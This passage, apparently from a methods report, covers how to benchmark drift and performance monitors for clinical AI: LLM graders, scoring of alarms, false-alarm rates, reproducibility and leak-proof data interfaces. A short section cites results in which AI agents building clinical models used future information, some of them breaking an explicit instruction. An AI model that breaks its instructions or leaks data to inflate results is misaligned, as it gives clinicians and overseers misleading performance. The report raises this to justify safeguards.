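Clinicians can't read every summary, so many monitors use a grader, a second language model that compares the summary with its source. Fox and colleagues tested eight simple grader designs on their pairs of clean and flawed notes. When the error was an addition or alteration, the graders ranked the flawed note below the clean one 79% to 94% of the time, with ties counted as half. For omissions, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance.

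The grader worked better when asked to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the summary. The table compares three graders on 1,000 summaries a month when the share of those with an omission doubles from 10% to 20%.

| Grader | Flags among notes with an omission | Flags among clean notes | Flagged at 10% | Flagged at 20% | Shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
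| Judges the whole note, eight votes | 42.3% | 32.1% | 331 | 341 | 0.7 |
| Lists and checks facts in one request | 36.9% | 6.2% | 93 | 123 | 3.3 |
| Checks each fact separately | 24.6% | 2.7% | 49 | 71 | 3.2 |

The fact-checking graders miss most omissions but could still support a useful monitor, because a monitor needs only a reliable change in the monthly total. The first grader flags more of the flawed notes than any other grader but would be nearly useless for monitoring.

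These rates are specific to the setup. The eight designs used one model family without extended reasoning, and a model from another family detected about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. The alarm limits also did not hold for real scribe notes. The researchers work at Composo, and the company's own grader, which was among those tested, also did badly on omissions.

### Agreement with clinicians

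*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Many of those that checked graders against experts found moderate to strong agreement, but agreement differed greatly between tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which even the best of five graders matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a grader separately for each criterion.

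The samples used to compare graders with clinicians are often small. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a study of rare disease reports, the grader and clinician agreed on factual accuracy in 23 of 30 assessments, on coherence in 24, on omissions in 26 and on citations in 24. With so few assessments, the true rate of agreement on factual accuracy could plausibly be from 59% to 88%.

Agreement can also be high when detection is poor. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study with 89% raw agreement on missing content. But if 10% of summaries omit something important, a grader that never reports an omission agrees with a perfect reviewer 90% of the time. Planted omissions would expose such a grader, because it would miss all of them.

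Clinicians' ratings are also an imperfect standard. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues write that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more. At least two clinicians should therefore grade each note in a validation set, and the benchmark should report how often they agree.

### When the grader changes

A change in the grader can look like a change in the clinical model. If an update makes the one-request grader in the table flag 10% of clean notes instead of 6.2%, it will flag 127 summaries a month instead of 93, even with omissions still at 10%. That is slightly more than it would have flagged before the update if omissions had doubled.

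Real changes can be much larger. In *One note in three*, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a grader of proposals, and the new version gave 93% of them the same score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of model versions on student essays. All five changes shifted the scores, by up to 133 points out of 1,000, and one model became unavailable during the study.

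A monitor should therefore keep the grader's version and instructions fixed, and the grader should preferably be an open model that the hospital can store. It also needs anchors, which are notes that clinicians have graded and that the grader scores again at regular intervals. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 anchor essays were enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

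*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a rule that uses anchors to find the cause of an alarm. The anchors and their human grades never change, so only the grader can alter the gap between its scores and those grades. If the anchors trigger an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards, the rule attributes the alarm to the grader. Otherwise, it attributes the alarm to the clinical model. On non-clinical data, the rule detected a change of grader version in all 60 runs. A stricter grading prompt was harder to identify, but the rule did so in 110 of 120 runs when it allowed up to 300 items for the anchors to trigger an alarm after the main monitor.

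If the grader and the clinical model change at about the same time, the rule identifies only the grader as the cause, and the hospital may dismiss a real decline. Both could easily change together if they run on the same vendor's model, so a benchmark should include this scenario.

Anchors also can't show that a fixed grader is failing on new kinds of notes. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a grader can start to disagree with people just because the cases change. A grader that clinicians validated on surgical summaries might do badly when psychiatrists start to use the system, while its scores on the old anchors stay the same. Clinicians therefore also need to grade a fresh random sample regularly, and the benchmark should count this work against the monitor's label budget.

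## Scoring a monitor

After a benchmark run, the designer has the dates on which harmful changes began and the dates of the monitor's alarms. To score the monitor, the designer first has to decide which alarms were correct.

### Which alarms count as correct

Cerqueira and colleagues use an acceptance window. If a change begins at time d and takes w to complete, an alarm counts as correct if it comes between d and d + w + m, where m is the longest acceptable delay. Any alarm outside the window is false, and a change with no alarm inside its window counts as missed. The window can open before d for real events that give early signs, but not for injected changes, which give none.

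Suppose sensitivity at one hospital falls abruptly from 0.60 to 0.45 at the start of month 13. If m is six months, the window covers months 13 to 18. A monitor raises alarms at the end of months 8, 16, 17 and 30.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Correct alarms / all alarms | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Episode recall | Changes with at least one correct alarm / all harmful changes | 1/1 = 1 |
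| Normalised detection time | (First correct alarm − d) / m | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| False-alarm rate | False alarms / time monitored | 2 in 36 months, or 0.67 a year |

These rules need some changes for hospitals. The alarm in month 30 counts as false, even though a fixed clinical model would still be missing 55 of every 100 returning patients. A hospital benchmark should treat such an alarm as late and count it as neither a detection nor a false alarm.

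Normalised detection time is supposed to run from 0 to 1, but it can exceed 1 for gradual changes. With w = 6 months and a transition of m = 3 months, an alarm on the last acceptable day scores 9/6, or 1.5. Dividing by w + m instead of w keeps the maximum at 1.

The designer must also decide what counts as one alarm. Episode recall treats several alarms in the same window as a single detection, and false alarms need a similar rule. In the tests by Roy and colleagues, the most sensitive setting of their CUSUM chart produced 59 false alarms, but they came from only 11 of 48 runs. If the chart crossed its limit once and stayed above it for five months, a hospital would probably investigate once.

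Some alarms are correct by chance. A monitor that raised an alarm at random in 5% of months would raise at least one in a six-month window 26% of the time. The designer can measure this chance rate by placing the same windows in no-change runs and counting how many contain an alarm.

Precision also depends on the length of the runs. Suppose a monitor detects the change in nine of ten runs and raises a false alarm every 20 months on average. If each run has 30 months outside the window, the monitor raises 15 false alarms and its precision is 9/24, or 0.38. If each run has only 10 such months, the monitor raises 5 and its precision is 9/14, or 0.64. The F1 score has the same problem because it includes precision. False alarms per hospital per year are a better basis for comparison.

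### Why average delay can mislead

Detection time is usually an average over the changes the monitor detected, so a monitor that detects only the obvious changes can look very fast. For this reason, Cerqueira and colleagues advise reading detection time alongside episode recall.

An extreme case comes from public health. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2009) added simulated hepatitis A outbreaks to 150 days of real case reports from Western Australia. It compared its own method, which estimates the probability that an area has switched to an outbreak state, with the established EARS charts. It calculated both the usual average delay and an adjusted average that counts each missed outbreak as a 28-day delay. The table shows results for 64 small, scattered outbreaks at two false-alarm rates.

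| Method | False alarms per 100 outbreak-free days | Outbreaks detected | Average delay, detected outbreaks | Average delay, all outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARS C2 | 0.8 | 10.9% | 3.0 days | 25.3 days |
| EARS C3 | 0.8 | 26.6% | 4.3 days | 21.7 days |
| Hidden Markov model, 14 days of data | 0.8 | 93.8% | 7.3 days | 8.6 days |
| EARS C2 | 4.5 | 85.9% | 6.0 days | 9.1 days |
| EARS C3 | 4.9 | 96.9% | 3.0 days | 3.8 days |
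| Hidden Markov model, 14 days of data | 5.1 | 100% | 5.0 days | 5.1 days |

At the lower false-alarm rate, EARS C2 misses nine outbreaks in ten. Its delay is the shortest of the three methods if only detected outbreaks count, but the longest if missed outbreaks are included. The choice of 28 days is arbitrary, but the hidden Markov model beats EARS C2 for any value above about eight days.

The same effect can hide how much a stricter alarm limit delays detection. When Roy and colleagues doubled the limit of their chart, the average delay for detected shifts rose from 1.46 to 2.87 windows of 1,200 patients each, but the chart detected only 38 of 48 shifts instead of 41. If each missed shift counts as a delay of 20 windows, the number that remained in the run, the average delay rises from 4.2 to 6.4 windows.

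For the readmission example, a sensible value for a missed change is the time until the hospital would have noticed it without the monitor, perhaps at an annual review. The benchmark should also report the share of all changes detected within one, three and six months, which doesn't require assuming a value for missed changes.

### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate

Because a lower alarm limit speeds up detection, a comparison of delays means little unless the false-alarm rates match. Matching them at one rate may not be enough. In the hepatitis study, EARS C3 was two days faster than the hidden Markov model at the higher false-alarm rate but missed almost three quarters of outbreaks at the lower one. A benchmark should therefore compare monitors at two or more false-alarm rates.

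The designer matches the rates in three steps:

1. Run each monitor on a set of no-change runs with many different alarm limits.
2. For each monitor, choose the limit that gives the target false-alarm rate.
3. Score the monitors at those limits on new runs, including new no-change runs.

A designer who chose the limits using the test runs would fit them to the noise in those runs. Watkins and colleagues set their limits and tested them on the same 150 days of background cases, so their rates may not hold in another year. Roy and colleagues' results varied widely between simulated cohorts. At their middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three cohorts, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another.

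This step is needed because a monitor's actual false-alarm rate can differ from the rate its developer intended. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, set one monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5% on validation data and measured 7.25% on new data. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), a CUSUM chart for a clinical model reached its target rate of 10% only as the set of clean reference data grew.

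*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* points out that a fair comparison of hospitals also has to allow for how many patients each one treats. Small samples can cause false alarms, as Singh (2026) found in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* by running five detectors once a day for 30 days on census data that never changed. One was the population stability index (PSI), which compares how earlier and current records are spread across ten ranges of an input. With the common alarm limit of 0.2, it raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on none with 300.

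Chance alone produces an average population stability index (PSI) of about 9/n per input for n records, which is 0.18 for 50 records. A fixed PSI limit would therefore cause constant alarms at a small hospital, so the benchmark should check the false-alarm rate separately for small and large hospitals.

### The "What Changed?" benchmark

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) matches false-alarm rates in this way. The benchmark has four kinds of artificial data stream, each with 20,000 records and ten random versions. In two, SEA and STAGGER, the link between inputs and outcome changes halfway through. In the third only the inputs change, and in the fourth nothing does. Oda tested each detector at its default setting, then looked for a setting with no false alarms on separate no-change streams.

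| Detector | What it tracks | Runs with a false alarm, default setting | With the limit set for no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | Errors | 18% | Misses 60% of SEA changes |
| DDM | Errors | 65% | No such setting found |
| EDDM | Errors | 100% | No such setting found |
| Page–Hinkley | Errors | 13% | Misses every SEA change |
| D3 | Inputs | 0% | Misses every SEA and STAGGER change |
| Oda's two-part monitor | Inputs, and their link with outcomes | 0% | Misses none |

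At its default setting, DDM missed only 5% of changes and detected some within 21 records, but it raised alarms in most runs even without a change. No setting that Oda tried stopped this. However, zero false alarms is a strict target. A hospital might accept one every few years, and DDM could have a usable setting at that rate.

Oda also adapted a published monitor called WATCH. It detected sharp changes much faster than Oda's own monitor, taking 34 to 51 records on STAGGER. But on two of five new streams with no change, it raised a false alarm at every limit tested.

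The two-part monitor's perfect record is promising, but it comes from only 40 runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9% of runs. The monitor was also slow, taking 500 to 1,650 records. Oda designed both the monitor and the benchmark. The streams are artificial and much simpler than hospital records.

All the detectors that track errors still raised alarms when only the inputs changed, even after Oda adjusted their limits. These alarms imply retraining, which Oda counts as the wrong response because the link between inputs and outcome had not changed. A benchmark of performance monitors should instead count such an alarm as correct if the new mix of patients was harmful, whatever the right remedy is, and as false otherwise.

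Late outcomes postponed detection by the length of the label delay, as in Lafrance and colleagues' experiment. Oda's monitor took 1,300 records to detect a change in the link when outcomes arrived immediately and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 records late. A benchmark can report the detection delay both from the onset of the change and from the arrival of the first affected outcome. The first shows how long patients were at risk, and the second is a fairer measure of the monitor because it excludes the wait for outcomes.

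### False alarms over many tests

Monthly tests at the 5% level would, as calculated earlier, raise about 18 false alarms at ten hospitals over 36 months. Even at a single hospital, if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁶ = 0.84

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. The table shows how much harder this makes it to detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.45 at one hospital in the readmission example.

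| The 5% applies to | Level of each test | False alarms expected, ten hospitals | Chance of detecting the fall each month | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each test | 5% | 18 | 92% | 1.1 months |
| One hospital for 36 months | 0.14% | 0.5 | 53% | 1.9 months |
| All ten hospitals for 36 months | 0.014% | 0.05 | 28% | 3.5 months |

Cutting the expected false alarms from 18 to 0.5 is worthwhile because it adds less than a month to the wait. The last step adds twice as much time and lowers the expected number by less than 0.5.

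A correction for repeated testing has to account for every source of repetition. Singh's correction accounted for testing 14 inputs but not for testing them over 30 days. Singh writes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables can't support that claim because they give identical counts with and without the correction.

CUSUM charts already allow for repeated testing at one hospital, because their limits correspond to an average run length, the average time between false alarms. For the chart in the first section, this is 465 months. The chance of a false alarm over 36 months is then roughly 7% at one hospital, but the chance of at least one across ten hospitals is 54%. Halme and Koivunen note that fixing the run length of each chart approximately controls the number of false alarms across all of them. They suggest that controlling the share of alarms that are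 false may be more useful.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, distinguish three such measures for a monitor that names the data streams it believes have changed:

- The false discovery rate is the expected share of named streams that have not changed.
- The family-wise error rate is the chance of naming at least one unchanged stream.
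- The per-family error rate is the expected number of unchanged streams named.

They also prove that the first two conflict with a finite average run length. Even if nothing ever changes, such a monitor will eventually raise an alarm, and everything it flags will be false. The false discovery rate at the first alarm is then 100%, even if that alarm comes after 10,000 months.

They solve this by dividing the error by the expected monitoring time. A network that accepts a false discovery rate of 10% over 36 months would allow 0.10/36, or 0.0028, per month. This implies an average of at least 360 months before the first false alarm anywhere in the network. By contrast, ten separate charts with a run length of 465 months would together raise a false alarm about every 46 months.

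Some stricter methods control the false discovery rate at every moment by raising the alarm limit over time. Halme and Koivunen warn that these methods can be very slow to detect a late change. A benchmark might not reveal this if every change began in month 13, so changes should begin at different times.

### Weighing missed patients against staff time

Months of delay are a poor measure of harm because the number of patients affected each month varies. If sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.45 at one hospital, the model misses 15 more readmissions a month. If the monitor raises an alarm three months after the drop, the model will have missed 45 more readmissions by then. The follow-up described earlier, which reaches 80% of flagged patients and prevents half of the readmissions among those it reaches, could have prevented 18 of the 45.

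At a hospital a tenth the size, the same delay leaves only four or five more readmissions unflagged. A gradual change also does less harm at first. In the earlier example of a three-month transition from 0.60 to 0.50, the model misses about 2 extra patients in the first month and 15 in the first three months.

False alarms waste staff time. Sibanda and Sibanda explain that a signal on a chart shows only that a rate has changed, and that staff must investigate to find the cause, starting with the accuracy of the data. Too many false alarms can also lead staff to ignore real alarms.

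Suppose that three of the ten hospitals each have a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 at some point during the 36 months. Two invented monitors detect all three:

- Monitor A takes two months each time and raises 12 false alarms.
- Monitor B takes five months each time and raises 2 false alarms.

Without either monitor, an annual check would find each change after six months on average. The extra unflagged readmissions are 90 with A, 225 with B and 270 with the annual check. If a hospital considers one false alarm as bad as k unflagged readmissions, the total harm is the number of unflagged readmissions plus k times the number of false alarms.

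| k | Monitor A | Monitor B | Annual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 235 | 270 |
| 20 | 330 | 265 | 270 |
| 30 | 450 | 285 | 270 |

Monitor A is better than B if k is below 13.5. When k is 20, A is worse than the annual check, and when k is 30, both monitors are. If an investigation takes 40 hours, A's ten additional false alarms take 400 hours to investigate, and its speed gets 135 more patients flagged, or about three hours per additional patient. That seems worthwhile for most hospitals, but a hospital with one analyst might disagree.

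The result also depends on how often harmful changes occur. With one change in 36 months instead of three, A would be better only if k were below 4.5. Benchmarks that put a harmful change in every run therefore favour sensitive monitors. The designer should weight the runs to match a plausible frequency of changes, and try several frequencies because nobody knows the true one.

Researchers in other fields have found similar reversals. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026), a study of industrial equipment, calculates the expected cost per faulty period as

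C = κR(1 − P)/P + (1 − R)

Here P is precision, R is recall, and κ is the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a missed faulty period. One detector had a lower loss than its closest rival only if κ was above 0.52. In *RESCUE*, a false alarm made the robot stop and restart its task. The monitor with the intended rate of 5% did worse than never intervening, by about 0.08 restarts per completed task.

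In *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks*, McBrien, Kleinman and colleagues (2010) scored seven detection methods on 1,095 simulated anthrax attacks by the lives, healthy years of life and money that early detection would save. They included missed attacks in the average. One method that had come last in an earlier comparison based on speed came second when scored by lives saved. Harm also rose unevenly with delay. Detection on any of the first three days saved about 1,400 lives, while a delay from day four to day five did more harm than one from day one to day two.

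The range of false-alarm rates mattered even more. The overall winner scored well when the researchers averaged over rates of up to one false alarm a day, which no health department would tolerate. When they averaged only over rates of up to one every ten days, it did relatively poorly and a different method won. A benchmark should therefore average only over rates that hospitals would accept, and publish delays and false alarms separately so each hospital can weight them itself.

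### Credit for naming the hospital and the cause

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the affected hospitals, so that staff know where to look. If a change affects hospitals 1, 2 and 3 and a monitor flags 1, 2 and 7, it has found two thirds of the affected hospitals, and one third of those it flagged are wrong. If a change spreads in stages, the benchmark designer should compare the flagged hospitals with those the change has reached by the time of the alarm, as Dandapanthula and Ramdas do. Flagging hospital 3 a month before the change reaches it then counts as an error.

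A benchmark should report the time to the first alarm separately from the time to correctly name an affected hospital. Naming hospitals takes more evidence than raising a general alarm, so a benchmark that scored only speed would favour monitors that name none.

Correctly identifying the cause of an alarm can also prevent unnecessary retraining. Oda compared retraining after every alarm with retraining only when the monitor attributed the alarm to a changed link. Both policies raised accuracy on the STAGGER streams from 0.604 to 0.862. When only the inputs had changed, retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labelled records and improved accuracy by 0.002. The selective policy avoided this retraining.

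*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that tests whether a model's performance has dropped sharply for any sizeable group of patients, then tests which input could explain the drop. When the researchers moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points. SHIFT identified the number of emergency department visits as a possible cause, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this input differently. After they corrected it, the change in inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any group.

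This example is convincing, although it compares two hospitals and not two periods. SHIFT keeps an input as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so it may give a small hospital a long list. A benchmark should test for this weakness by giving less credit for longer lists, for example a quarter of full credit if the true cause is one of four listed.

The designer also has to define what counts as the true cause. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, the effects of two inputs changed, but one change was too small to matter. A rival method flagged both inputs, while SHIFT flagged only the one whose change was harmful, which is the correct result for a performance monitor.

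When several harmful changes happen together, the designer can replay the records with each change alone to see how much it contributes to the drop in performance. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) estimates such contributions from data, for example how much performance would fall if the annotation protocol changed but the scanner did not. A monitor that makes such estimates could earn partial credit based on how close they are to the replayed values.

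Roy and colleagues' results show why a benchmark should sometimes omit the true cause from the monitor's list of candidates. Their diagnostic identified the cause in all 144 simple cases. When they gave it the wrong inputs to examine, it failed in all 48 cases where the model was at fault, reporting no problem in 36 and attributing the problem to the data in 12. The wrong attribution is arguably worse, because it leads investigators to look in the wrong place. A monitor that answers "cause unknown" should therefore score higher than one that names the wrong cause.

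Like average delay, a diagnosis score can mislead if it covers only detected changes, because the easiest changes to detect may also be the easiest to explain. A monitor that detects 5 of 20 changes and explains all 5 scores 100%. One that detects 18 and explains 12 scores 67%, although it explains more than twice as many. Dividing by all 20 changes instead gives scores of 25% and 60%.

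## Making the benchmark reproducible

Two teams that run the same monitor on the same benchmark should get the same scores. Published simulations often can't be fully reproduced. Heather, Monks and colleagues (2025), in *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research*, tried to regenerate the results of eight healthcare simulations from public code. They fully reproduced four. The other four took 18 to 28 hours each, and for one of these they reproduced only one of eight results.

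Most of the obstacles to reproducing the studies were simple omissions. Six of the seven studies that compared scenarios left out the code for them, three gave no random seeds, and none listed the version of every software package. In half of the eight studies, parameters in the code differed from those in the article. All eight teams had shared their code, compared with only 8% of the 564 papers in an earlier review, so the typical study is probably harder to reproduce.

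### What to fix and publish

A scenario file should contain every number that defines a run, in a format the simulation software reads directly. If the tables in the article come from the same file, they will match the code.

The software also needs a random seed, a number from which it generates a repeatable series of random numbers. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, advise setting the seed once and storing the generator's state at the start of each run, so that anyone can repeat a single run that went wrong. Restarting the generator carelessly can make runs overlap. In their example, each run used four random numbers, three of them reused from the run before. The monitor should have its own stream of random numbers. If it shared the simulator's stream, any extra numbers it drew would change which patients came next, and two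 monitors would be tested on different patients.

Even with the same seed, results can depend on unrecorded details such as the order of the input data. In *When bad adjustment looks good*, Karim (2026) examined Plasmode 0.1.0, a package that resamples real patients and simulates their treatments and outcomes. The package sorted one copy of the patient list but not another, so almost every patient got a treatment probability calculated for someone else. Patients' characteristics predicted their simulated treatment with an AUROC of 0.503, which rose to 0.841 when the input was sorted beforehand. Two deliberately flawed ways of estimating a treatment's effect also looked as good as the correct ones until Karim fixed the order.

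The package gave no warning, so designers should check the generated data as well as the settings. In the readmission example, they would measure how much sensitivity falls in the altered records. Another easy check is to shuffle the rows of the input file, without changing the dates, and rerun the simulation. Average results should stay about the same.

The clinical model has to stay fixed too, because a monitor's score depends on the model it monitors. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) tested three detectors with three classifiers on the same kind of artificial data. The score in the table rises with the time between false alarms and falls with detection delay and missed changes.

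| Detector | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree | Adaptive Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 10.4 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| CUSUM | 14.2 | 40.4 | 22.9 |
| DDM | 29.6 | 1.1 | 14.4 |

DDM ranks first with one classifier and last with another. Even the first-place score is a poor reason to choose DDM, which missed 70% of the changes in that test and scored well only because it raised so few false alarms.

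The model shouldn't keep learning either. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) found that a model that keeps learning can recover before a monitor raises an alarm. A benchmark should therefore publish a frozen model, or one frozen version for each date in the update schedule. If a vendor won't release its model, the designer can publish the model's prediction for every stored record. Those predictions are enough to simulate changes to outcomes, but the vendor would have to run the model again for any change to the inputs.

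The release should also include a licence and a container, a file that bundles the code with the exact software it needs. Heather and colleagues could recreate old Python setups but not old R ones. Half of the eight models they studied initially had no licence, so nobody could legally reuse them.

### What a monitor may see each day

The monitor should never have access to the whole dataset. Instead, an interface hands over the data one simulated day at a time:

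1. Release the day's discharges, with the model's inputs, predicted risks and flags.
2. Release the outcomes that become available that day, and any corrections to earlier ones.
3. Delete records whose storage period has ended, as the FAMOS platform did after 30 days.
4. Ask the monitor for alarms and store them permanently before the next day begins.

EMDOT has a simple version of this. Zhou and colleagues describe experiment code that requests data for a simulated deployment date and receives only the matching groups of patients. A monitor's interface needs finer control, based on the date each value became available.

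*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents that build clinical models, treats a value calculated from several others as available only when the last of them is. Its checker rejects any calculated value with undeclared sources. Otherwise an agent could hide a patient's length of stay inside a "risk score" that is supposed to be available at admission.

Some records have no usable date. Diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV carry no time stamp, and staff typically assign them at discharge, according to *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026). That study of intensive care deaths replaced all its earlier results after an audit found that one input, the total length of stay, was unknown at the time of prediction. If a designer has to assume a date for such values, the scenario file should record that date.

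### How leaks arise

Stored records may already contain leaks, which give a monitor information that it would not have in a hospital. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (Bui, Tran and colleagues, 2026) audited a benchmark of 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 patients. Each patient's labels came from a single hospital stay and were copied to all of that patient's X-rays, so 32% of the X-rays had labels from a later stay. In a replay of these data, a monitor could receive a diagnosis in March that doctors did not make until October.

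Many patients in the X-ray benchmark appeared in both the development and test data. The best models scored 0.737 on F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding cases. A lookup table that copied the diagnoses of any earlier patient with an identical health record scored 0.717. On patients who were not in the development data, models that used only health records scored 0.322, worse than labelling everyone as ill (0.335).

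A designer can test whether outcomes reach the monitor too early by adding a month to the label delay in the scenario file. The alarms of a monitor that relies on outcomes should then come about a month later. If they don't, outcomes are probably reaching the monitor by another route.

Instructions alone don't reliably prevent leaks. In tests by Bao and colleagues, two recent AI agents used inputs from after the prediction time in all 20 runs when given no instructions about timing, and in none of 20 when told to predict at admission. Two older models broke the same instruction in 13 of 20 runs. The interface should therefore enforce the rule, especially if AI agents write the monitors.

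Injected changes can leak too. If the records come from a public database, a monitor could contain a copy of the originals and find the change by comparing the test records with them. Limiting the monitor's file size and internet access makes this harder, and using unpublished records rules it out. If every change begins in month 13, a monitor can also score well by always raising an alarm in month 14, so the onset should be random in each test run.

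### Tuning with one hospital left out

Most monitors have adjustable settings, such as the allowance k and limit h of a CUSUM chart. To avoid fitting them to the test scenarios, a benchmark can adapt the leave-one-dataset-out tuning that Cerqueira and colleagues used. With hospitals, the procedure becomes:

1. Set aside one hospital, and leave out of the tuning any others that share its laboratory or record software.
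2. Try 30 random settings of each monitor on the remaining hospitals. Cerqueira and colleagues used the same number.
3. Keep the setting that detects the most harmful changes without exceeding the target false-alarm rate.
4. Run that setting on the hospital set aside.
5. Repeat for each hospital, and report all ten results as well as their average.

Tuning detectors can change how they rank. Cerqueira and colleagues found that tuning raised the median F1 of most detectors, and they attribute STEPD's strong results largely to tuning. Iovine and colleagues kept every detector at its default settings to avoid fitting them to particular datasets, but acknowledge that this probably penalised some. A benchmark should report results for both tuned and default settings, since a hospital without a statistician will probably use the defaults.

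The result at the left-out hospital shows what a buyer could expect from settings chosen elsewhere. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) warns that thresholds set at a single site can't be transferred directly to other hospitals. Small hospitals are most at risk, because the same alarm limit can cause far more false alarms there. A second test of each monitor is therefore worthwhile, with its alarm limit reset using the left-out hospital's own earlier data.

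Changes that affect the whole network need different start dates in tuning and testing. Otherwise, tuning on nine hospitals will reveal when the change starts at the tenth. The ten results are also not independent, because any two tuning sets of nine hospitals share eight.

### Hidden test scenarios

Public practice scenarios let developers find errors in their code, but developers will also tune their monitors to those scenarios. The final comparison should therefore use hidden scenarios, with teams submitting their code for the organisers to run.

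Repeated submissions gradually reveal the hidden scenarios. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a monitor that all detect 80% of changes, and each is scored on 100 hidden runs. If the errors are independent, the highest score will average about 87% by luck alone. LeakBench runs its final test once, after the agent is frozen. A monitoring benchmark could do the same, or allow two or three attempts and publish every score.

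Outsiders can't reproduce a result on scenarios that stay secret, so the organisers can run the benchmark in rounds. Before each round, they publish a hash, a short code computed from the hidden scenario files that would change if anyone edited them. After the round, they publish the files and write new ones for the next.

### Three ways round restricted patient data

Privacy rules usually prevent a benchmark from simply publishing its patient records. Each way round this has a cost.

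| Option | Who can repeat the test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Credentialed access: researchers sign an agreement and receive the records | Anyone who qualifies | Few suitable databases, often with altered dates |
| Sending the monitor to the data: hospitals run the code and return only scores | Only the participating hospitals | Staff time at every hospital, and errors that outsiders can't see |
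| Synthetic release: anyone can download artificial patients | Anyone | Less realistic patients, and a privacy check if the generator learned from real ones |

Access terms vary even within one study. The cancer registries that Zhou and colleagues used require two agreements, and the national COVID-19 data require registration. The Pennsylvania data are private, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the study. Because agreements usually forbid passing records on, a benchmark that relies on credentialed access should publish the script that injects the changes instead of the altered records. It should also name the exact release of the data, as Zhou and colleagues do.

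Bao and colleagues show that sending code to hospitals can work on a large scale. They analysed 1.94 million admissions at 14 hospitals inside the hospitals' own systems and exported only summary results. But they excluded two hospitals because recorded mortality was implausibly low, and a reader can't check that decision without the records.

The best benchmark would probably use synthetic patients for practice and real records, kept inside hospitals, for the hidden test. If the monitors rank very differently on the two, the synthetic patients are a poor guide to performance on real records.

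### A complete scenario

The table specifies one practice scenario for the readmission example. All its values are invented.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Hospitals and volumes | Ten hospitals with 1,000 discharges a month each. Without follow-up, 100 of these patients would return within 30 days |
| Period | Months 1 to 36, after 12 months of reference data with the same clinician behaviour |
| Clinical model | One frozen version everywhere, with 150 flags a month at each hospital and no updates |
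| Harmful change | Hospital 3, abrupt, from the first day of month 13 to the end. Relabel correctly flagged patients as not returning with probability 0.25, and unflagged patients who did not return as returning with probability 15/810. Sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.45 |
| Harmless change | Hospital 6, from the first day of month 20. Multiply new creatinine results by 1.03. Sensitivity falls by less than 0.01 |
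| Definition of harm | Sensitivity at a hospital more than 0.05 below its reference level, based on outcomes without follow-up |
| Label delay | Returns: three days after the patient comes back. Non-returns: 30 days after discharge. For a random 2% of patients, the outcome never arrives |
| Clinician behaviour | Staff see only the flags. A random 80% of flagged patients get follow-up, which prevents half of their readmissions. Unflagged patients get none |
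| Order of steps | Injected changes, then follow-up, then label delays |
| Permitted data | Inputs, predicted risks and flags on the day of discharge, follow-up a week later, and outcomes when available. Storage for 24 months. A central monitor may combine all hospitals |
| Acceptance window | Six months from the onset |
| Randomness | Seed 2026, with separate streams for the simulator and the monitor |
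| Runs | 500 with the harmful change and 1,825 without it |

Hidden versions would draw the affected hospital and the onset at random. Other scenarios would vary volumes, the size of the change, delays and the clinicians. Morris and colleagues recommend varying such factors together where possible, because changing one at a time can miss interactions. For example, a long label delay might matter little at a large hospital but make a monitor useless at a small one.

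### Three simple baselines

A monitor should have to beat very simple alternatives, especially when researchers judge a detector by a model's accuracy after retraining at each alarm. *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* shows that under this method even a procedure that detects no change can improve accuracy. In *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026), one classifier did better on eight of 11 data streams when reset on a fixed schedule than when reset by either of two well-known detectors, DDM or ADWIN. With another classifier, the schedule beat both detectors on only four streams.

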